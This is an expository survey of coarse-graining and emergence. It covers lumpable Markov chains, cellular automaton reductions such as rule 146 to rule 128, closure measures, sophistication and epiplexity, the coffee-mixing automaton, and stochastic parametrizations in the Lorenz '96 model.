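Now suppose that C leads to A with probability 0.6, to B with 0.3 and to itself with 0.1. An agent that sees only A and D can no longer treat D as one state. Just after leaving A, the chain is equally likely to be in B or C, so its chance of returning to A is 40%. If it stays in D for another step, it is more likely to be in B than in C, and the chance drops to 37%. To forecast as well as possible, the agent would have to remember how long the chain has been in D.

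A chain is weakly lumpable if the groups form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, though perhaps not for others. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four states. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. If the chain is equally likely to start in any of the four states, the sequence of As and Bs looks like a series of fair coin tosses. An observer who sees only the letters can then only guess the next one, although an observer who sees the original states always knows it. If the chain starts in state 1, the next letter is certain to be A, and only the letters after that behave like fair coin tosses.

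### Coarse-graining the elementary automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. In the simplest family, the elementary automata, the cells form a single row and each is either 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number:

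| Pattern of three cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell's next value, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell's next value, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle cell's next value, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these rules produce patterns that look random or highly intricate. Wolfram conjectured that most such rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the state after a million steps much faster than running all million steps. He also suggested that irreducibility in nature explains why scientists have had so little success modelling complex systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that this argument assumes the predictor wants to know the state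 of every cell. Scientists usually want only coarse information, which they may be able to predict even when there is no shortcut for predicting every cell.

To test this, they tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. The fullest account is by Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a projection P, which turns each block into a single coarse cell, and a coarse rule B, such that

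P(A^N(row)) = B(P(row))

for every possible starting row. On the left, the original rule A runs for N steps and the projection follows. On the right, the projection comes first and the coarse rule runs for one step. If the two always agree, an agent can discard the fine detail at the start and never need it again.

Any given projection can be checked in a finite number of steps, because a block's contents after N steps depend only on that block and the two beside it, or 3N cells in all. The researchers ran the rule on every pattern of 3N cells and checked whether the coarse values of the three blocks always determined the coarse value of the result. The projection failed if two patterns had the same coarse values but their results did not.

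The number of projections makes the search difficult. There are 254 useful ways to turn blocks of three cells into a single black or white cell, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of them for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a second method that allows coarse cells to have more than two values. They merged two block patterns, then merged any others necessary to keep the coarse rule consistent, until no more merging was needed. The attempt fails if all the patterns end up in one class. Together, the two methods found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules.

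This success rate is far higher than expected by chance. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules reduce to a two-valued rule. A block of two cells has four possible patterns, so the rule for blocks is a rule for four-valued cells, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules of that kind can be reduced. The eight entries of the original table completely determine the block rule, however large the blocks are, so block rules are not random. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that this is why coarse-graining so often works, and that nearly every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. Their evidence is numerical.

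### How rule 146 becomes rule 128

Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, while under rule 128 every black region that borders a white cell shrinks steadily until it vanishes. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that rule 146 reduces to rule 128 when cells are grouped into blocks of three and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black.

The table shows that under rule 146 a cell becomes black only from 111, 100 or 001. Two adjacent black cells can come from 1001, which contains both 100 and 001. But three adjacent black cells can come only from 11111, because every other sequence of five cells contains a pattern that produces a white cell. Those five black cells must have come from seven black cells, and those seven from nine. A block of three cells is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start, which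 is rule 128 applied to blocks.

The corresponding projection fails with blocks of two. An agent that sees only which blocks are all black sees both 00 11 00 and 10 11 01 as white, black, white. Two steps later, the middle block is 11 in the first case and 00 in the second.

One update of a coarse cell replaces nine updates of the original cells. Rule 128 also allows a much bigger shortcut, because a coarse cell is black after t steps only if it and its t nearest neighbours on each side were black at the start. To predict the coarse state of a block of rule 146 after 300 steps, an agent only has to check whether 603 particular cells were all black at the start.

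However, if the starting row is random, only one block in eight is all black initially and one in 512 after three steps, so the agent soon forecasts white nearly everywhere. That forecast is correct, but it leaves out the intricate patterns that keep forming among smaller groups of cells. The reduction helps an agent predict how long large black regions last, but is almost useless for anything else.

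Other reductions keep more detail. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. An agent that records only the number of cars in each pair of cells can still follow stretches of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

### Detail that matters and detail that doesn't

A coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call irrelevant and relevant. A difference between two block patterns is irrelevant if the original rule soon erases it, whatever surrounds the block. Discarding such a difference loses no information about long-run behavior, much as merging pasts into causal states loses no information about the future. Under rule 146, discarding irrelevant differences removes 2 of the 64 patterns for blocks of six cells and 652 of the 2,048 patterns for blocks of eleven.

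The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant detail. Changing a few cells in the original row may leave every coarse cell unchanged but affect an ever wider area of the original row as the rule runs. The coarse rule still works because the projection removes these later differences as well as the initial one. Only coarse-graining that discards relevant detail can turn a complicated rule into a simple one, because an agent that discarded only irrelevant detail would still have to follow all of the original rule's long-run behaviour.

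Rule 110 shows that such a simplification may carry very little information. This rule can perform any computation a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Yet it reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step and keeps it white. The reduction groups cells into blocks of five and colours a coarse cell black only if its block is 01010. Rule 110 can never produce that sequence, so every coarse cell is white after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this is trivial. The reduction proves that an irreducible system can have a predictable coarse description, but this description contains only the fact that one pattern never appears.

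They found a better example in a 14-valued automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other cellular automaton. The design leaves part of its rule table open. When the researchers filled the gaps with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged, the automaton reduced to a four-valued one in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly tracks three types of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated. Computational irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out every prediction about a system, but it may still rule out the ones an agent needs.

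The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions that result from swapping left with right, black with white, or both. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a faster search that abandons a projection as soon as part of it leads to a contradiction. On a laptop, it covered every reduction from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. Song and Grochow list as an open question whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all, since a failed search at one block size doesn't rule out success with larger blocks.

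### Informational, causal and computational closure

A coarse description either passes the tests for lumpability and for automata or fails them. Information theory can also measure how badly it fails. Let X be the fine state and Z the coarse one. The description has informational closure if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows the coarse history would predict the coarse future no better by learning the fine detail as well. In the three-state chain where B and C both lead to A with probability 0.2, this quantity is zero. In the altered chain, where C leads to A with probability 0.6, the fine state adds about 0.07 bits about the next coarse state. In the four-state chain whose letters look like coin tosses, it adds a full bit.

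Predicting the next state of a closed description may still require its earlier states. If a system cycles through four states and the agent labels them A, A, B and B, the current label doesn't determine the next one. But the last two labels do, so knowing the original state wouldn't improve the agent's predictions of the labels. Strong lumpability is stricter, because it requires the current coarse state to be enough.

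Rosas and colleagues compare informational closure with two other properties. To define causal closure, they consider two minimal memories for predicting the coarse future, one built from the fine history and the other from the coarse history alone. The coarse description is causally closed if the two memories have equivalent states, so that every distinction that matters for the coarse future is visible at the coarse level. They prove that causal and informational closure always occur together. The word "causal" is justified only if the fine description includes everything that affects the system; otherwise, the comparison is only about prediction.

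The third property, computational closure, holds when merging causal states of the fine process gives the causal states of the coarse process. Informational closure guarantees this if the coarse state depends only on the current fine state, but the reverse does not hold. In the four-state chain, the letters look like coin tosses, so they have a single causal state, which results from merging all the causal states of the original chain. The chain is therefore computationally closed, but an observer of the letters still misses one bit at every step, so an agent that wants to ignore fine detail safely should look for informational closure rather than computational closure.

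One case study is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, this count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so the count is informationally closed. With 40 molecules, an agent can track 41 possible counts instead of about a trillion arrangements and forecast the count just as well.

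This works because the molecules are interchangeable. If 20 of them moved twice as readily as the other 20, the total count would no longer be closed, because a chamber full of fast molecules would empty sooner. The agent could fix this by counting the two types separately, which gives 441 combinations, and it still would not need to track individual molecules.

### What closure leaves out

A variable can be closed and still not be worth tracking. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, point out that assigning the same value to every state gives a perfectly closed description, because its future is always known. Assigning a random value unrelated to the system also gives a perfectly closed description, because the fine state doesn't help predict that value. Rosas and colleagues filter out such cases by looking at the causal states.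 A constant and a series of independent random values each have only one causal state, so their method classes both as trivial.

That filter still admits variables that are no use to a particular agent. Under rule 150, a cell becomes black if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are black. On a ring of cells, each cell affects three cells, including itself, so the number of black cells always stays odd or always stays even. Rosas and colleagues count this parity as a non-trivial closed variable because it stores one bit indefinitely. But if all starting rows are equally likely, knowing the parity doesn't help an agent tell whether any particular cell is black.

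Exact closure is also rare. Rosas and colleagues describe lumpability as the exception, and the three-state chain suggests why, since B and C must lead to A with exactly equal probability. A small mismatch does little harm. If C led to A with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, knowing the fine state would add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information per step, because this information grows roughly as the square of the mismatch. When the mismatch is larger, the agent must replace the missing detail with a memory of the past or a noise term, as weather models do. Scientific fields probably rely on approximate closure routinely. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) treats closure as the mark of a well-defined level of description, but notes that the boundaries between levels are sometimes unclear.

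### Trading accuracy against computing cost

Wolpert and colleagues propose to start from what the agent wants to predict. The agent then chooses a compression that turns the fine state into a coarse one, a rule that runs the coarse state forward, and a way to read the prediction off the result. The best combination minimises

K = κ × (computing cost) + α × (prediction error),

where κ and α set how much the agent cares about each. The computing cost can include the effort of measuring the system in the first place. For example, someone who wants to predict the centre of a flock of 1,000 birds could track 6,000 numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. Depending on how the birds respond to each other, 15 numbers might do almost as well, describing the flock's centre, momentum and shape.

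A constant description now scores badly whenever the agent could have predicted something useful. If the system is pure noise, the constant is best because it takes no computing and loses no predictive information. The formula also allows imperfect closure. In the altered three-state chain, merging B and C adds 0.07 bits of uncertainty per step about whether A comes next, and the agent should merge them if the penalty for keeping them apart is larger than that.

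Wolpert and colleagues call the work of Israeli and Goldenfeld particularly interesting, but note that Israeli and Goldenfeld judge ease of prediction only qualitatively and don't specify a quantity that the coarse rule has to predict. They also criticise the common practice of judging how much computation a model needs by its number of variables. A model with 10 variables that all affect each other needs 100 multiplications per step, whereas one with 20 variables that each depend on only three needs 60.

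Finding the best description is much harder than defining it. The minimum amount of computation needed is in general uncomputable, so Wolpert and colleagues suggest fixing the size of the coarse description in advance or searching only a limited family of compressions. One established method keeps the directions in which the system varies most and drops the rest, but it does not explicitly account for how much computation the reduced model needs. Rosas and colleagues suggest estimating a system's causal states from data, then applying existing algorithms to find lumpable groups. The first step is the main obstacle because a large system may have too many causal states to estimate reliably.

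## Separating structure from noise: cream mixing into coffee

An agent looking for a coarse description has to decide which details belong to a pattern and which are noise. Entropy does not distinguish between them. When cream mixes into coffee, for example, entropy rises the whole time, but the interesting structure appears and then vanishes. At first, the cup is easy to describe as a layer of cream on top of a layer of coffee. As the two mix, they form swirls and tendrils that take much longer to describe. Once they have mixed completely, the cup is easy to describe again.

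In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson recounts that the physicist Sean Carroll asked why physical systems seem to follow this pattern. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) gives the universe as a second example. The universe began as a smooth, hot plasma, now contains stars and galaxies, and in about 10^100 years should consist of thinly scattered particles.

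A complete description of an evenly mixed cup would consist almost entirely of the positions of individual drops of cream. A model can leave these out, because knowing that the cup is evenly mixed is enough to predict how it will look a minute later. While the cream is still mixing, the model must include any large tendrils, because they affect where the cream goes next. An agent therefore has to work out which information from a full description belongs in its model. Statistical complexity measures the memory needed to predict a random process with known probabilities, but an agent may have only a single object, such as one picture of the cup.

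### The shortest program that prints a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A string recording a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

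Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), applies to single strings and needs no probabilities. No algorithm can compute it for every string, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. K(x) is highest for random strings, so it is no better than entropy as a measure of structure.

### A model, then the data given the model

In 1974 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed separating the two by describing a string in two parts. The first part is a model, S, which is a set of strings that includes x. The second part picks x out of the set, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Together they are one way of describing x, so

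K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S|,

apart from a small constant. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), Peter Grünwald and Paul Vitányi give the example of a series of astronomical observations. The first part would contain the laws of gravity, and the second would contain the measurement errors.

Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, with 0s in all the even positions and coin tosses in the 500 odd positions. We can compare several models for it, ignoring the few dozen bits that the instructions themselves take:

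| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Even positions are 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Even positions are 0, and the first 200 odd positions are as in this string | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| This very string | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The first model leaves out the pattern, so its total description is 500 bits too long. The other three give equally short descriptions, but the last two store coin tosses in the model. The best model is "even positions are 0", because it is the simplest one that keeps the total at its minimum.

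Kolmogorov's structure function covers all these trade-offs at once. For each limit R on the complexity of the model, it gives the size of the smallest set available:

h(R) = min log₂|S|, over sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ R.

For the example string, h is close to 1,000 when R is too small for the model to include the pattern, and it drops to 500 as soon as R is large enough. After that, each extra bit in the model shortens the second part by only one bit, until h reaches zero when R is about 500. The best model is at the bottom of the steep drop. A string of 1,000 coin tosses has no steep drop, because each extra bit in the model shortens the second part by only one bit from the start.

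Grünwald and Vitányi also apply this idea to lossy compression. Someone who has to send a picture of rain over a slow channel could send only the fact that it shows rain, and let the receiver fill in the drops at random. The new picture would serve as well as the original for most purposes, but its squared error would be larger than a plain grey rectangle's, because the drops would be in the wrong places.

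In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Nikolai Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for every string and every limit on the model's complexity, the shortest two-part description gives a best-fitting model within that limit. An agent could therefore approach such a model by searching for ever shorter descriptions. But no algorithm can get steadily closer to the number that measures fit, so the agent would not know how well its current model fit the string.

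### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel's sophistication, from 1987, is the complexity of the simplest model that keeps the total within c bits of the minimum:

soph_c(x) = min K(S), over sets S that contain x and have K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

The example string has low sophistication, because its only pattern takes a few dozen bits to state. A string of 1s and a string of coin tosses also have low sophistication, as they should under a measure of structure. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a theorem of Gregory Chaitin. A given system of axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and the same therefore holds for sophistication.

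Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, is also the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities. Their models are probability distributions instead of sets, which makes little difference. More importantly, an investigator can require the model to reproduce particular features. Suppose the first 100 coin tosses in the example string also serve as a serial number. If an investigator needs that number, any acceptable model must contain those 100 bits, so the effective complexity is about 100 bits higher than the sophistication.

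The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that a data set has no single effective complexity, because it depends on the investigator's interests. For example, a long record of temperatures contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and slower changes in climate, and someone studying one of these may treat the others as noise. This is a good objection to treating effective complexity as a property of data alone, but it matters less for an agent with a definite purpose, which has to choose a distortion measure anyway.

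Sophistication doesn't require this choice, but it is even harder to estimate than K(x), because it requires searching jointly over models and ways of picking out the string. According to Vitányi's *Meaningful Information*, no algorithm can approximate the sophistication of every n-bit string to within n/(10 log n) bits, even if given K(x).

Sophistication can also depend heavily on the arbitrary constant c. The most sophisticated n-bit strings have a K(x) only slightly below n, so a small increase in c makes the set of all n-bit strings an acceptable model, and the sophistication falls from nearly n to almost nothing. One remedy is to add c to the sophistication and minimize the total over all values of c.

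That remedy doesn't help with coffee. Aaronson and colleagues show that a simulated cup almost never becomes sophisticated. Suppose a short program simulates the mixing using random numbers. It takes very few bits to describe the set of pictures that the program is about equally likely to produce after a given number of steps, and the actual picture is almost certainly a typical member of that set. The program and the number of steps are then an adequate model, and any tendrils count as noise.

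### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues therefore used a cruder measure, which they call apparent complexity. They blurred a picture of the cup, compressed it and recorded the file size. This in effect fixes the model in advance as the set of all pictures that look the same when blurred.

The simulated cup is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step one particle of cream swaps places with a neighbouring particle of coffee. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of them can share a cell.

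To blur the picture, the researchers replaced each cell with the average of the square around it. They then sorted the averages into three shades, for mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, and compressed the result with the program gzip. They estimated entropy from the compressed size of the original grid. In both versions, entropy rose as the cream spread, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and peak entropy in proportion to the number of cells.

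The method itself produced some of this complexity. As the cream spreads, the blurred picture can become a smooth gradient, and some row of cells will lie on the boundary between two shades. Tiny random differences then determine the shade of each cell in that row, so the row looks like a series of coin tosses, which gzip can't compress. Rows are longer in a wider grid, so this artefact could explain why the peak grew with the width.

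To remove the artefact, the researchers used seven shades instead of three. If a cell was within one shade of the most common shade in its row, they also changed it to that shade. The peak flattened in the non-interacting version but remained in the interacting one.

For the non-interacting version, they also proved that apparent complexity stays low. Each particle wanders independently, and the expected amount of cream at any point depends only on its height and the time. In a large enough square, the actual amount is almost always close to the expected amount. Anyone who knows the grid's width n and the number of steps t can then calculate the whole blurred picture, up to small corrections, so its complexity is at most about

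log₂ n + log₂ t

bits, plus a constant. For a grid 1,000 cells wide after a million steps, the two logarithms add up to about 30 bits. With ten shades, the proof requires squares well over 66 cells wide on a grid of that size.

A few days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found a serious error in the experimental part. In a June 2014 update to the blog post announcing the paper, Aaronson explained that a 2009 result by Thomas Liggett implies that apparent complexity stays low in the interacting version too. The remaining peak was probably noise that the correction had failed to remove at the boundaries between shades.

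The automaton is therefore not an example of structure that rises and falls. An agent could predict the blurred cup from a single curve of the average amount of cream at each height. Real coffee probably forms tendrils because currents carry neighbouring drops together, and random swaps do not do this. Aaronson suggests a different model, in which the tip of a tendril wanders randomly through the coffee and leaves a trail of cream. He also expects a standard model of a magnet to have high apparent complexity near its critical temperature, where it has aligned patches of many sizes, but he bases this only on looking at a picture.

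Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which details to blur. They argue that averaging over neighbouring cells is a natural choice, because particles affect only their neighbours and observers see large features more easily than small ones. This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't determine the size of the squares or the number of shades. In this experiment, the boundaries between shades were enough to create a false peak.

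### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Sophistication misses the tendrils in coffee because it gives the model unlimited time to run. A real agent can't simulate every drop, so it may need to learn how tendrils behave. Finzi and colleagues define structure for an observer of this kind. They consider a random source of data X and all programs P that can do two things within a time limit T: generate samples, and calculate the probability P(x) of any given data x. The best program, P*, minimises

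|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E denotes the average over the data. As in Kolmogorov's two-part description, the first term is the model and the second is the data given the model. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce it. But an observer with limited time can't work out the seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if the generator is secure, nearly every bit of its output is noise to such an observer, and that the output's epiplexity is close to a small constant.

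Adding a time limit to sophistication would give all strings the same low sophistication. The model could always be "run the following program, and stop it after T steps", which is equally short for every string, with everything else in the second part. Epiplexity avoids this because the model has to calculate how probable the data are, which it can't do well without capturing the pattern itself.

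Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up the gap between the network's prediction error and its final level over the course of training. The total is low for random data, where the error never falls, and for simple data, where it falls almost at once. A more rigorous method encodes the trained network explicitly and usually gives a value several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order, but both depend on the type of network and how well it is trained.

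In one experiment, networks with one to nine layers saw a row of 64 cells from an elementary automaton and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers estimated the information in 100 million symbols of output for three rules:

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Seemingly random | High | Low |
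| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

An observer with unlimited time needs only eight bits to specify any of these rules, and can then compute the later row exactly from the starting row. By that standard, none of the three data sets has much structure or any noise. But the networks learned rule 15 easily, because after 48 steps the row is the original shifted by 48 places. They made no progress on rule 30, one of the rules that nobody has managed to coarse-grain. They kept improving on rule 54 as they used more computing power.

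The structure in rule 54 can disappear again if the observer has enough computing power. In a second experiment, with 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description. Its epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because the networks learned more about the moving patterns in the rows and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself, which takes few bits to store but many steps to apply. An agent with less time to compute may therefore need a larger model than an agent with more time.

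The best model may also need to be more complex than the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the network. Hiding cells takes almost no extra code, but five hidden cells leave 32 possible starting rows, and the network must rule out the wrong ones as it reads the result. The estimated epiplexity grew with the number of hidden cells, and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially.

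Data with high epiplexity may teach a network things it can use on other tasks. Networks that learned to work out a chess game's moves from its final position had higher epiplexity than networks that learned to predict the final position from the moves. After further training, the first group did about as well as the second on chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) proved that two representations can have the same score on a simplified substitute for epiplexity even though one allows perfect classification and the other does no better than chance. This can happen because the score doesn't depend on which features of the data a representation keeps.

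## Clouds and eddies smaller than the grid in weather and climate models

A weather model has to use a blurred picture of the atmosphere, much as Aaronson and colleagues blurred their pictures of coffee. It typically divides the air into boxes and stores one temperature, one humidity and one wind for each. In many climate models the boxes are about 100 kilometres wide, whereas a cumulus cloud may be only one kilometre across. Halving the width of the boxes takes eight times as much computing, because each layer then has four times as many boxes and the time steps must be half as long. Going from 100 kilometres to 100 metres would take about a billion times as much, even with no extra layers.

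Leaving out small motions biases the large ones, because the equations multiply quantities together and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose half of a box contains air that is 1°C warmer than average and rises at 1 metre per second, while the other half is 1°C cooler and sinks at the same speed. The average vertical wind is zero, so a model that uses only averages moves no heat upwards. In reality, both halves move heat upwards. The missing transport is

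average(w × T) − average(w) × average(T),

where w is the vertical wind and T the temperature. Clouds cause a similar problem. A box at 95% humidity would contain no cloud if it were uniform, but a real box has damp patches whose clouds reflect sunlight and release heat.

Modellers estimate such effects with a subgrid parametrization, a formula that uses the values the model does store. Fluid dynamicists also call this a closure, although the coarse description is not closed in the exact sense that applied to some cellular automata. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025) explain in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* that this is because many detailed states of the air have the same averages but evolve differently, so a single coarse state has a distribution of possible futures.

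### A toy atmosphere with two scales

Researchers often test parametrizations on a model that Edward Lorenz designed in 1996. It has a few slow variables X, arranged in a circle like weather systems around a line of latitude, and many fast variables Y, which play the part of storm clouds:

dX_k/dt = −X_{k−1}(X_{k−2} − X_{k+1}) − X_k + F − (hc/b) Σ Y_j

dY_j/dt = −cb Y_{j+1}(Y_{j+2} − Y_{j−1}) − cY_j + (hc/b) X_k

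The sum covers the fast variables attached to X_k. The products of neighbouring variables represent winds carrying air, the next term in each equation is friction, and F is a steady supply of energy. h sets how strongly the scales affect each other, b sets how small the fast variables are, and c sets how fast they change.

The forecaster sees only the slow variables and must replace the sum with a formula. Arnold, Moroz and Palmer (2012), in *Stochastic Parametrisations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz '96 System*, used 8 slow variables, each with 32 fast ones attached, and set h = 1, b = 10 and F = 20. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of real weather. They ran the full system for the equivalent of about 40 years, recorded the true value of the missing term, and fitted it with a cubic function of X.

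With c = 10 and X = 5, the curve gives a correction of 6.2, and the true value typically differs from it by about 2. With c = 4, the two scales are closer in speed and the correction is harder to estimate. At X = 5 the curve gives 2.5, and the typical error is 2.1, nearly as large as the correction. Arnold and colleagues consider c = 4 more realistic because observations of the atmosphere show no gap between large and small scales.

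The cubic curve is a deterministic parametrization because it always gives the same answer for the same X. Wilks notes in *"Superparameterization" and Statistical Emulation in the Lorenz '96 System* that such a formula can give at best the mean influence of the missing scales.

### What the missing variables turn into

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which the physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed in the 1960s, shows what an exact formula would have to contain. A system with one visible variable x and one hidden variable y is enough to show the idea:

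dx/dt = −ax + by

dy/dt = −γy + dx, where d is a constant.

The second equation has an exact solution for y in terms of the past of x and the starting value of y. Putting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = −a x(t) + bd ∫ e^(−γ(t−s)) x(s) ds + b e^(−γt) y(0),

where the integral runs from time 0 to t. The hidden variable has gone, and three terms have taken over. The first depends on the present value of x. The second is a memory of its past, because x affected y earlier and y is still passing the effect back. The third depends on the unknown starting value of the hidden variable, so the forecaster can treat it only as noise.

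Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026), in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, stress that the same three kinds of term remain in nonlinear systems, although the terms are far more complicated. In the small example, the third term dies away because the hidden variable only decays. Clouds and eddies keep disturbing each other, so their contribution continues to fluctuate. These fluctuations are random only to someone who can't see the clouds and eddies, since the full equations may contain no randomness.

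The memory term is rarely practical to calculate. In *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling*, Wei, Qadeer and Stinis (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the term from the history of the visible variables. It predicted four test systems, including Lorenz's, more accurately than the alternatives they tried and was more stable over long runs.

If γ is large, the hidden variable forgets quickly and the formula becomes much simpler. The memory term shrinks to (bd/γ)x(t), which depends only on the present, so an ordinary parametrization can include it. Klaus Hasselmann built a theory of climate on this case in 1976. He treated the temperature of the sea surface, which changes over months, as the slow variable and daily weather as noise:

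dT/dt = −λT + noise,

where T is the departure from the average temperature and λ is the rate at which the sea returns to it.

For example, suppose each day's weather warms or cools the sea by about 0.02°C at random. After 100 days, the sea would typically be 0.2°C warmer or cooler than when it started, ten times the effect of one day. If the sea also loses 1% of any departure from its average temperature each day, typical departures level off at about 0.14°C. The sea can therefore have unusually warm or cold years without any outside cause. To predict such a system, an agent needs to know only how strong the weather's daily effects are, not when each one will come. But this simplification works only when one part of the system changes much faster than the other, and clouds don't change much faster than the weather around them.

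### Noise that remembers

Arnold and colleagues added noise to the cubic curve and tested whether it improved forecasts. In the simplest version, the noise e at each step was either independent of the last step or followed

e(t) = φ e(t−Δt) + σ √(1−φ²) z(t),

where z is a fresh random number with variance 1, σ is the typical size of the noise and φ is the share that carries over. In the full system, φ was 0.986 with c = 10 and 0.993 with c = 4. A step represents only 36 minutes of weather, so the errors of the cubic curve take about 1.8 and 3.6 days, respectively, to fade to a third or so of their size.

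Because these errors persist, they push the forecast the same way for days instead of largely cancelling as independent errors would. With φ = 0.986, their total over a long period is typically about 12 times as large as for independent errors of the same size.

Daniel Wilks tested both kinds of noise in this system in 2005, but he also started his forecasts from slightly wrong values. Arnold and colleagues started theirs from the exact slow values, so any spread among the forecasts came from the noise. They made 40 forecasts from each of 300 starting points and checked them three days ahead. Without noise, the 40 forecasts from each starting point were identical, and on a score that heavily penalises misplaced confidence, they did worse than a forecaster who ignored the current weather and quoted long-run frequencies.

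Independent noise improved the forecasts, and persistent noise improved them further. The forecasts remained good even when the strength and persistence of the noise were somewhat wrong. This is encouraging because nobody can measure these precisely in the real atmosphere. With c = 4, varying the size of the noise with the state of the system also helped.

Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, repeated the comparison with c = 10 and newer methods. They ran each model for the equivalent of more than a century and compared how often X took each value with how often it did so in the full system. Their measure, the Hellinger distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

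| What replaces the fast variables | Distance from the true long-run distribution |
|---|---|
| Cubic curve | 0.042 |
| Cubic curve with uncertain coefficients | 0.042 |
| Cubic curve plus persistent noise | 0.031 |
| Neural networks that learn the distribution of the missing term | 0.052 to 0.072 |

The second row shows the difference between uncertainty about a formula and uncertainty about what the formula omits. With enough data, the forecaster knows the best coefficients almost exactly, so the small remaining uncertainty in them barely changes the forecast. The scatter around the curve, which comes from what the formula omits, is as large as before.

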